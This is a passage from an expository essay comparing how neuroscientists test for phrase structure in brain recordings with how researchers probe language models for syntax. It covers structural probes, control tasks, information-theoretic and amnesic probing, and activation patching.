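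Some philosophers leave out the third criterion, the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need it, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes. Both papers may be right about the definition, but errors are still useful to experimenters, because a signal that follows a listener's mistake is hard to explain by the words alone.

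The phrase-rate peak meets the information criterion only for a coarse property, namely whether the stream contains two-word phrases. If half the streams contain them, a perfectly reliable peak would supply one bit of information. But the peak's height is one number for a whole recording, so it carries no information about whether *dry* or *fur* ends a phrase. The voltage over time may carry more information, since the decoder identified sentence lengths from single responses.

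It is hard to tell from one person's EEG even whether they are grouping words into phrases. Ding and colleagues played sentences to 16 native speakers of English and found a significant phrase-rate peak in only seven of them when measuring evoked power, and in nine when measuring phase coherence. The other listeners presumably grouped the words equally well, so a missing peak is weak evidence that a person isn't grouping.

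### What a misrepresented phrase would look like

The height of the peak can't misrepresent a particular phrase, because it can be the same whichever neighbouring words the listener groups together. To find a misrepresented phrase, researchers need to measure the brain's response to individual words in a sentence that listeners sometimes group incorrectly.

One suitable test sentence is *While Anastasia was eating lunch was served to other students*. A listener who misinterprets it completes the phrase *eating lunch* at the word *lunch*, while one who interprets it correctly starts a new clause there. If researchers have already found a brain response that marks the end of a phrase in ordinary sentences, they could play this sentence without prosody, ask afterwards whether Anastasia was eating lunch, and compare the brain responses to the word *lunch* between people who say yes and people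 who say no.

If the phrase-end response appeared mainly in the people who said yes, it would misrepresent the sentence but match how those listeners understood it. This would be much better evidence than a peak, because neither word class nor acoustics could explain the difference between listeners. *Eating* is a verb and *lunch* a noun on either reading, and everyone hears the same sound.

It would still have weaknesses. Some people would say yes just because it seems likely. A listener may also avoid the mistake by imagining a pause after *eating*, in which case the response could reflect imagined prosody.

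Before calling a signal wrong, one also has to say what it is supposed to represent. If German listeners imagine a break after *mag* in *Lars mag das Bild*, a signal that groups *Lars* with *mag* is incorrect if it represents syntax but correct if it represents the imagined prosody. Harding settles this by specifying the task and the property in advance. For a brain, one would have to find out whether later processes treat *Lars mag* as a grammatical phrase or only as a stretch of speech.

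Researchers also need independent evidence of which words listeners grouped. Otherwise, they could attribute any peak that didn't fit their account to a listener's error. The small peak that Zhao and colleagues found for nouns with random words could mean that listeners mistakenly heard phrases like *electricity fake*, or that their brains simply responded to nouns.

### Evidence that listeners use the signal

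The 16 English speakers also had to notice when three random words interrupted a series of sentences. People with a larger response at the sentence rate did this better. Ding and colleagues found no such correlation at the phrase rate or the syllable rate, so the result doesn't support the claim that listeners use phrase-rate activity.

The correlation is modest evidence even for the sentence rate. Eight of the 30 trials contained random words, so someone who called every trial normal would score 73%. The average score was 72%. The correlation seems to use this score, which is a crude measure of how well people noticed the random words.

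Under Weichwald and colleagues' rules, a better measure still wouldn't settle the matter. Brain activity comes before the button press, but the experimenter can't set it at random. When the two vary together, the activity is only a potential cause of the press, because something hidden may cause both. Ding and colleagues suspect that differences in attention explain the differences in performance, since the sentences were easy for native speakers. Attention could increase the sentence-rate response and, separately, help people notice the random words.

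Other experiments change the listener's state or task. Ding and colleagues cite work by Makov and colleagues, who found weaker tracking of phrases and sentences during sleep, although the sleeping brain still processed the basic sound. Tracking also changed when listeners in other experiments watched a silent film, grouped nouns by a rule or imagined a melody. But none of these results shows that understanding depends on this tracking. A sleeping person stops following the conversation, imagining how it sounds and remembering it, and the phrase-rate response weakens. Any of these changes could explain the others, or sleep could cause each separately.

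In the framework that Weichwald and colleagues use, *X* is a cause of *Y* if

*P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*))

changes with *x*, where "do" means that somebody sets *X* from outside. Sleep, distraction and instructions set the state of the listener. To test whether the brain uses the phrase-rate signal, researchers would have to set the signal itself and leave the rest alone, as Harding requires for networks.

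Brain stimulation comes closer, but much of it is too imprecise to isolate one feature of neural activity. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends magnetic pulses through the skull to affect neurons. De-Wit and colleagues point out that a standard TMS pulse, like a brain injury, disrupts the rate, timing and pattern of firing together. If people then misunderstand sentences, the stimulated region probably matters for understanding, but the experiment doesn't show whether the slow rhythm does.

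Varying the frequency of stimulation is more informative. In an experiment by Romei and colleagues that de-Wit and colleagues describe, people looked at large shapes made up of small ones. Faster transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) favoured the small shapes and slower TMS the large ones, even though the pulses went to the same part of the brain. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues also measured the receiving area. Inducing fast activity in V1 increased activity in V4, a later visual area, while inducing slow activity in V4 increased activity in V1.

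A comparable test for phrases could use an ambiguous expression such as *old men and women*, spoken at an even rate without prosody. Researchers would stimulate at the phrase rate and shift the pulses by half a cycle between trials. If the rhythm groups words, a cycle that ends after *men* should favour the reading in which only the men are old, and one that ends after *old* should favour the reading in which the women are old too. People should recognize the individual words equally well in both cases. The clicks of the TMS coil would need to be carefully masked, because a listener who hears one after *men* may take it for the end of a phrase.

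## Whether a probe finds structure the network computed

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly, which they can't do in a brain, and train a probe on the results. But a probe could recover a sentence's syntax for three reasons. The network may have computed the syntax. The words and their order may make most of the syntax easy to guess, so that the network only has to pass them on. Or the probe may have learned to parse from its own labelled training examples. A probe's score can reflect all three at once, and researchers have developed several controls to separate them.

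### A tree as a set of distances

The best-known example is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) applied to the language models ELMo and BERT in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Both models date from 2018, so the scores are outdated, but researchers still use the method and argue about what it shows.

The target is a dependency tree, which links words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In *dry fur rubs skin*, *dry* depends on *fur*, and both *fur* and *skin* depend on the verb *rubs*. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. *Chef* is one link away from *was*, while *store* is four links away, although it is right next to *was* in the sentence. Anyone who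 knows all the distances can draw the tree by joining the words that are one link apart.

The probe estimates these distances from the activations *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ at two words:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The matrix *B* picks out and rescales some directions in the activations, since most of the information in them is unrelated to syntax. Training adjusts *B* until the squared distances match the numbers of links as closely as possible, averaged over all pairs of words in a large set of parsed sentences.

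Squared distances suit a tree because of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose that *B* puts the four words at these points:

- *rubs*: (0, 0, 0)
- *fur*: (1, 0, 0)
- *dry*: (1, 1, 0)
- *skin*: (0, 0, 1)

Each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others. *Dry* and *skin* are three links apart, and their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For every other pair, the squared distance also equals the number of links between the words. A word's squared distance from the origin also gives its depth, the number of links between it and the main verb. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to find depth.

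To test the probe on new sentences, they joined each sentence's words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and calculated the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction. They also measured how well the predicted distances correlated with the true ones.

| What the probe received | Correct links (%) | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| No network: each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
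| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors, with nearby words counting most | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| An untrained layer on top of those vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The first row shows that about half of all links join neighbouring words. Even if the probe found every one of those in BERT, it must also have found about two-thirds of the longer links to reach 82.5%. A habit of joining neighbours is therefore not enough to explain the score. It would be enough for *dry fur rubs skin*, where all three links join neighbours, so the sentences of 2016 would make a useless test of this probe. (They would also test something slightly different. The link from *fur* to *rubs* crosses the boundary between the two phrases.)

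In the brain studies, the one-plus-three Mandarin sentences served a similar purpose by ruling out a fixed habit of hearing syllables in pairs. A rule that joins neighbouring words can't be ruled out as clearly, because it is often correct in a dependency tree. Researchers can only measure how much a probe improves on that rule.

Hewitt and Manning argue that their probe can't learn to parse by itself, because it did badly on word vectors without context. But those vectors also lack information about word order, which weakens the comparison. The probe's design supports their claim better. It compares two words at a time without access to the rest of the sentence, so any information about the other words has to come from the network. The probe could still learn some general rules, such as placing an adjective close to a noun just after it. It can also be fairly large, since BERT-large has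 1,024 activations per word in each layer and a full matrix *B* therefore contains about a million adjustable numbers. However, the scores stopped improving once *B* kept 64 to 128 dimensions, so whatever the probe used takes up a small part of the activations.

### Longer links and newer models

An average over ordinary sentences can hide failures on difficult ones. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe on BERT-large and on two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also tested the Polar Probe, which additionally predicts the direction and type of each link. They trained both probes on ordinary text, then tested them on artificial sentences that varied one property at a time.

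Putting three words between a subject and its verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, lowered the probes' accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth. In *The cat that the fox chases moves*, *fox* and *chases* stay adjacent however many clauses surround them, but accuracy was lower with more surrounding clauses. For the deepest links in ordinary text, the probes did little better than distances between the raw activations, which involve no trained matrix. The probes also did poorly on sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, where the nearest noun is not the subject.

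Such errors may arise because the network represents distant links poorly, or because the probe misses the way it represents them. The probes were trained on text in which short links are common, so a bias towards short links may have improved their training scores. The Polar Probe received the same activations as the structural probe but lost accuracy more slowly as distance increased, so at least some of the structural probe's weakness must lie in the probe itself. Brain researchers face the same ambiguity when a listener who clearly understands English shows no phrase-rate peak.

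Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depended on how predictable the words were. They measured this by surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to the word in its context. Surprisal had little effect on accuracy, so the probes probably do not recover only frequent word combinations. This test corresponds to the 2016 English sentences in which the probability of the next word stayed constant, although surprisal still varied here. On the other hand, researchers can calculate the exact probability that a language model assigns to a word, but they can only estimate what a listener expected.

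Overall, the probes still scored well above the raw activations. Probes can therefore find syntax in the newer models, as in the older ones, but an average score overstates how much of the tree a probe can recover in difficult sentences.

### Labels that nobody could have computed

A probe that has learned the task by itself should also be able to learn a task that has nothing to do with language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this idea to measure how much a probe can memorize. Their main example was English word class, which has 45 labels in the text collection they used. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For instance, *fur* might always have label 17 and *skin* label 4.

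The network can't have computed these labels, because the experimenters invented them afterwards. A probe can get them right only by identifying each word from the activations and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They also tested links between words. For the control, they again chose at random whether each word in the vocabulary would always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table gives the results for the first layer of ELMo.

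| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Word class | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer is itself a small neural network, with 1,000 hidden units. It was no better than the linear probe at identifying word classes but much better at memorizing arbitrary labels. For links between words, it learned the meaningless task slightly better than the real one. The bilinear probe, which combines the activations of two words through a single matrix as the structural probe does, also had a considerable capacity to memorize.

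A probe with low selectivity could have memorized its answers, but it may not have. Hewitt and Liang's further tests suggest that memorization was often unnecessary for high accuracy. When they cut the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on word class hardly changed (97.2%), but accuracy on the control task fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, is commonly used to prevent memorization but did not reliably do so.

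Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent word class better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that a probe can use this to guess the class.

The random-label control detects only what a probe memorizes about individual words, which is a limitation when studying syntax. A probe might also learn a general rule, for example that a noun just before a verb is usually its subject. That rule would not help on the random task, so the probe could have high selectivity and still do part of the parsing itself. Belinkov makes the related point that it is less clear how to design such controls for properties of whole sentences.

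The shuffled syllables of 2016 are the closest equivalent to a control task in the brain studies, since they show what the analysis finds when there is no structure. But shuffling changed what people heard, whereas a control task keeps the sentences and changes only the labels. A Fourier transform also has no adjustable weights, so it can't memorize anything. Random labels become directly relevant when brain researchers train a decoder, which they must do to classify single responses.

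### No more information than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole attempt to keep probes simple. They define the purpose of probing as measuring how much information the activations *R* carry about a linguistic property *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H* is entropy, as before, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. A poor probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it underestimates the information. Under this definition, researchers should always use the probe that performs best, however complicated it is.

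The definition leads to an awkward theorem. The argument has three steps:

1. BERT always computes the same activations from the same sentence. It therefore can't add information about the sentence's syntax that the sentence itself lacks.
2. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activations. An ideal observer could therefore work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so nothing gets lost either.
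3. The activations and the sentence *S* thus carry exactly the same amount of information about syntax: *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

A perfect probe would therefore reveal something only about English, not about BERT. The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, as long as different sentences give different activations. So if carrying information about syntax were enough to count as representing it, almost any network would represent syntax.

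The theorem is compatible with BERT doing syntactic work, because a network can build the structure of a sentence without adding any information about it, by making the structure more accessible than it was in the words. Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them out adds no information, but finding them takes a calculation and makes them much easier to use.

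Pimentel and colleagues accept this way of rescuing the method and call for a precise definition of "ease of extraction". They also concede that simple probes may show whether later parts of a network could easily use the information. Their disagreement with Hewitt and Liang is therefore partly about whether to measure how much information there is, which a powerful probe estimates better, or how accessible it is, which a restricted probe shows better.

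Accessibility is hard to measure because it depends on what is used to read the activations. Belinkov describes a proposal by Voita and Titov, who calculate the length of the shortest message that could convey the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must be longer if the probe makes mistakes or needs to be complicated. This length is more informative than accuracy alone, but it still depends on the type of probe.

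Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They call the difference the gain:

gain = *H*(*T* | fastText) − *H*(*T* | BERT)

The study used a multilingual version of BERT and covered eleven languages. In English, uncertainty about a word's class was 3.61 bits before the probe saw any representation, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. Most English words belong mainly to one class, so context adds little. For the type of grammatical link between two given words, such as subject or object, uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT.

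They describe this last result as a gain of at most 12% and conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. But the 12% is a share of the original 4.48 bits. Context matters in the uncertainty that fastText left, and BERT removed more than half of that, which makes the result look much less modest.

Some of the estimated gains were negative. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about word class with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. True gains can't be negative, since BERT's activations also identify the words. The information must have been in the activations, but the probe could not extract it with limited training text. This is good evidence that, in practice, information can be present without being accessible to a probe.

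The English speakers in the 2016 study illustrate the same difference, because the Mandarin recordings gave them all the information about phrases that native speakers received. The theorem applies only partly to the brain. The brain is noisy and forgets much of what it hears, and the sensors that record it lose more information, so brain recordings carry less information than the sound rather than exactly the same amount.

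### Networks with random weights

In Hewitt and Manning's experiment, the structural probe found 59.8% of links from an untrained layer, 10.9 points more than joining neighbouring words in a chain. The layer had the same design as ELMo's first layer, but its weights were random, so it had not learned syntax. It did combine each word with its neighbours, so the probe could use word order and nearby words. Most of the improvement came from simple departures from the chain.

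A probe can therefore score high when the activations hold a mix of useful cues and the probe learns which of them go with the tree. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a bilinear probe found 79.9% of links from the same kind of untrained layer, while a probe with a hidden layer found 86.5%. Since the layer was untrained in both cases, the extra 6.6 points must come from the more powerful probe.

A linear probe for word class was almost as accurate on the untrained layer (96.3%) as on ELMo's trained second layer (96.6%). But its selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained layer, compared with 31.4 on the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognizing individual words when the layer was untrained. Hewitt and Liang also cite Zhang and Bowman's finding that trained networks clearly outperform untrained ones when the probe has fewer examples to learn from. Both results suggest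 that training makes the information easier to extract, which the two accuracy scores alone do not show.

The difference between ELMo's 77.0% and the untrained layer's 59.8% is evidence that training helped, but it doesn't show that ELMo learned to compute trees. Training could instead have made the activations better at distinguishing *fear* the noun from *fear* the verb, and a probe with access to the correct word classes would find more links. The untrained layer also took ELMo's learned word vectors as input, so the baseline removes only what ELMo learned about context, not what it learned about single words.

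A trained network can also encode a property that it doesn't need for its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on examples that all had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes learn to predict it anyway. A network can pass on information from its input simply because training didn't make it discard it.

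No brain study can include an adult brain with random connections. The closest comparison is between listeners before and after they learned the artificial language in the 2016 study. But those listeners were already fluent in a natural language, whereas an untrained network has had no training in combining words.

### Invented words and changed genders

Word meaning could help a probe find links, just as it could help a listener group words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by taking English sentences with known trees and replacing many of the content words with invented ones that had the same word class and the right endings. The resulting "jabberwocky" sentences kept the same trees. They trained the probes on normal sentences only, then tested them on both versions.

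They used large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three models from 2018 and 2019. One of their two probes was the structural probe. The other, the perceptron probe, learns distances that lead directly to the correct tree. All the results got worse with invented words:

- With the perceptron probe, the percentage of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points. BERT nevertheless stayed 20.4 points ahead of word vectors that included position but no context.
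- With the structural probe, the researchers compared correlations of distances. BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017.
- GPT-2 scored 0.580 with the structural probe, slightly less than the 0.584 that comes from joining each word to the next.

The simple baseline in the second comparison ignores the words. For each sentence length, it always gives the tree with the most common links. It does well partly because few trees are possible without labels or directions. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others. With labels and directions, there would be more than a billion.

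Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that existing probes use meaning, and that the probes' success should not count as evidence about syntax. The drop makes it plausible that the probes use meaning, but invented words also deprive a network of grammatical information, as they did the Dutch listeners. The activations for invented words may also differ from anything the probe was trained on, so the probe could fail even if the network had found the right links. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recognize this problem and say that a fair test would also train the probes on jabberwocky, but they did not have enough invented words to do that.

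Diego-Simón and colleagues expected probes to work well on nonsense, because surprising words barely affected accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because an invented word lacks the familiar class and requirements that an unlikely word in a real sentence still has. Syntax tracking in the Dutch listeners also weakened far more with jabberwocky than with absurd sentences made of real words. In both fields, then, losing word knowledge may matter more than losing a sensible meaning. The parallel is imperfect, because listeners can lose interest in nonsense while a network can't, and the Dutch analysis did not use a probe trained only on ordinary sentences.

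Researchers can avoid unfamiliar words by swapping one real word for another. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this with grammatical gender in Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. Their program changed the gender of a noun and of every word that has to agree with it, so that *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer", masculine) became *la programadora talentosa*. It did this even when the result was odd, turning *the woman gave birth to 6 babies* into *the man gave birth to 6 babies*.

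In ordinary Spanish text, probes predicted gender from a whole sentence's activations more than 90% of the time. When the researchers added the altered sentences, accuracy dropped to about 60%, not far above chance, so much of the original success must have come from other words that tend to accompany one gender or the other. Isolating gender was easier than separating grammar from repeated word classes in Mandarin, as Zhao and colleagues did, because Spanish gender can change without affecting how the words group.

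### Predicting the activations

Word identity is the hardest of these cues to rule out, because it helps a probe predict almost every linguistic property. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reversing the prediction. Its encoding probe predicts the network's activations from known properties of the words, first with all the properties and then with one group left out. If leaving out syntax doesn't make the predictions less accurate when word identity is still included, the apparent syntax was probably just word identity.

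They measure the result as unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the probe fails to predict:

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares)

contribution of syntax = UV(without syntax) − UV(with everything)

Suppose word identity alone explains 40% of the variance, syntax alone explains 30%, and both together explain 45%. Removing syntax then lowers the explained variance by 5 percentage points, and removing word identity lowers it by 15. The remaining 25 points could come from either, so the method assigns them to neither. This makes it a strict test for syntax, and a syntax contribution above zero is hard to dismiss as a by-product of the words.

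Shen and colleagues applied the probe to BERT-base and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech-processing network from 2020. They represented the words by fastText vectors and the syntax by properties including each word's class, its type of link and its depth in the tree. Removing the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic properties did, but removing either increased it in all the models. They concluded that syntax contributes something word identity can't explain.

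This is better evidence than a high score from an ordinary probe. However, the group of syntactic properties included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. Neither requires any parsing, and BERT receives each word's position as part of its input. Removing the group also removes position, so position could account for some or all of the apparent contribution of syntax. A separate test with position always included would settle this. The fastText vectors also leave out context, so the contribution attributed to the syntactic labels may include the effect of anything that distinguishes two uses of the same word. Shen and colleagues warn that each group's contribution depends on how many properties it contains and how detailed they are.

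Their results for speech show that a property can be easy to decode while having very little influence on the activations as a whole. Ordinary probes on the basic wav2vec2 model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more than the speaker did in the encoding probe. In another version that the researchers had trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance in the activations.

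Neuroscientists have long used encoding models of this kind, and the statistical controls for prosody in recordings of natural speech follow the same logic. But a brain recording contains noise that no property of the sentence can predict. A network's activations depend only on its input and weights, so any variance the encoding probe leaves unexplained must come from properties it omits or from relationships too complicated for its weighted sums. Networks therefore allow a more complete accounting, but the amount of variance a property explains is still an uncertain guide to its importance, because a small difference in the activations could strongly affect later layers while a large one has no effect.

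## Interventions that test whether a network uses and builds a structure

A probe can recover a number from a network perfectly even when that number has no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct an example with three inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the network works as follows:

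| Hidden unit | Weights on the inputs | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 0 |

The output is 0 × 5 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4 = 9.

If an experimenter changes unit 1 from 5 to 500, the network still outputs 9, so it does not use the sum in unit 1 to produce its answer. Someone who recorded only units 1 and 3 might instead conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, as a person might. A probe would seem to confirm this, because unit 1 always equals the sum of the first two inputs. A control task with random labels would not expose the mistake either, because the probe only has to copy one number.

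Geiger and colleagues test such hypotheses with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one the network computes for a different input. For the inputs 6, 1 and 5, unit 1 holds 7. If the network added unit 1 to the third number, replacing unit 1's original value of 5 with this 7 would change the output from 9 to 7 + 4 = 11. The output stays at 9, so the hypothesis is wrong.

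### Removing a property

Harding's test for whether a network uses a property requires researchers to remove it from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions the probe relies on. For a single direction *w* of length one, *h* becomes *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, so the probe's weighted sum is now zero for every word.
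3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the network and measure its performance.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base, which had to predict the word at each position. Deleting any directions can lower accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the network the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

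| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) | Word accuracy after deleting the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Word class, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

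Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The result for word class is convincing because deleting it reduced accuracy far more than deleting random directions did. Accuracy fell most for function words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting word class reduced its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

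The evidence that BERT uses the type of grammatical link is much weaker. Elazar and colleagues conclude that it does, but they had to delete 738 of 768 dimensions to remove this property. That lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, while deleting 738 random dimensions lowered it by 82. When the words were hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either deletion.

The phrase boundaries are the closest parallel to the phrase-rate peak. A probe could find them far more often than guessing would (guessing is right about 59% of the time), yet BERT predicted words slightly better when information about them was deleted. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT could do well by copying, and the result doesn't establish that it ignores phrases. When the words were hidden, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about phrase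 ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% after random deletion. BERT may also use phrase boundaries before the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues deleted this information from earlier layers, the losses with hidden words were largest around layers 5 to 7.

The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers might still use the property in another form.

### Replacing one activation with another

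Activation patching is the general name for replacing part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on *The Eiffel Tower is in* and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on *The Colosseum is in*, but insert the stored activations at that component.
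3. Check whether the model now answers *Paris* instead of *Rome*.

If it does, the component carries information that affects the answer. Unlike removal, this test predicts a particular new answer, which general damage to the network is unlikely to produce.

Geiger and colleagues used the method to test whether BERT combines phrases as a tree-shaped procedure does. BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for sentences such as *every baker eats no bread*. The procedure first works out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines those relations into an answer. For each relation, the researchers swapped BERT's activations between two examples and checked whether its answer changed as the procedure predicted.

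Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location the researchers tested. Patching had the predicted effect at only a few of these locations, most clearly in the fourth layer. The network matched the procedure only on subsets of the 1,000 examples, but a second network that performed poorly on the task matched it on much smaller subsets.

This is better evidence than a probe score that BERT combines phrases, but the training data included pairs of phrases labelled with their relations. Without these examples, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a network would learn the intermediate steps from whole sentences alone.

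### Counting squares

The parts of a network where a property is easiest to decode may not be the parts that affect its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, and it counted up to ten objects without error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each one. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the whole image for the final answer.

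In the most revealing test, one image contained objects A and B and another contained only A. The researchers replaced A's token in the one-object image with A's token from the two-object image. A looks identical in both images, so the swap should change nothing if A's token describes only A. But in the middle layers, the swap changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1.

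| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Class | Final | Yes, above 90% | Yes |

The final-layer object tokens clearly contain decodable information that the network doesn't use. In a standard vision transformer, the last step reads only the class token, so nothing in the object tokens can affect the answer by then.

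The middle-layer object tokens are harder to interpret. Patching moves everything in a token, so its effect doesn't show that the token represents the count. In a test with three objects, moving the rectangle's token into an image with only that rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The token seems to carry something that raises or lowers the count, rather than the count itself, which would explain why the probe did poorly. The probe may also have had too few examples, with roughly 750 training images for about 7,700 parameters.

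Huang and Chang suggest that the class token has no effect in the middle layers because later layers keep adding information from the object tokens. They call this explanation preliminary, and they checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images in one network. If they are right, patching at one layer can miss a token's role because later layers correct the change.

### What a truth probe reads

The same mismatch can occur within a single set of activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the 2024 language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual questions.

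They first split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum in which few terms are active at once:

*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is for a given input. If the probe's weights are *w*, its score is approximately Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*w* · *d*ᵢ).

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, which measures how much weight the probe gives a feature. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" or "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average.

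They then deleted features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting equally many features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random sets changed 1%. Deleting the probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's score. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the deletions had not simply broken it.

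The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Deleting the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features. The researchers had chosen the shared features partly because the model's answer was sensitive to them, so their larger effect is unsurprising.

Part of the mismatch comes from ranking features by weight alone. A feature with a large weight adds nothing to the probe's score if it is never active. When the researchers chose 16 features by combining weight with activity, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers, more than deleting the 16 shared features did. The features that determine the probe's score therefore seem to affect the model's answers more than the first comparison suggests.

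In a test of 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". This did not improve the model's accuracy or make it honest. The features influence which answer the model gives, but the experiment doesn't show that they represent whether a statement is true.

### Complete and selective interventions

An intervention can mislead in two ways. If it leaves some of the property behind, the output may stay the same even though the network uses the property. If it also alters other properties, the output may change because of them. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call an intervention complete if it fully changes the property and selective if it leaves other properties alone.

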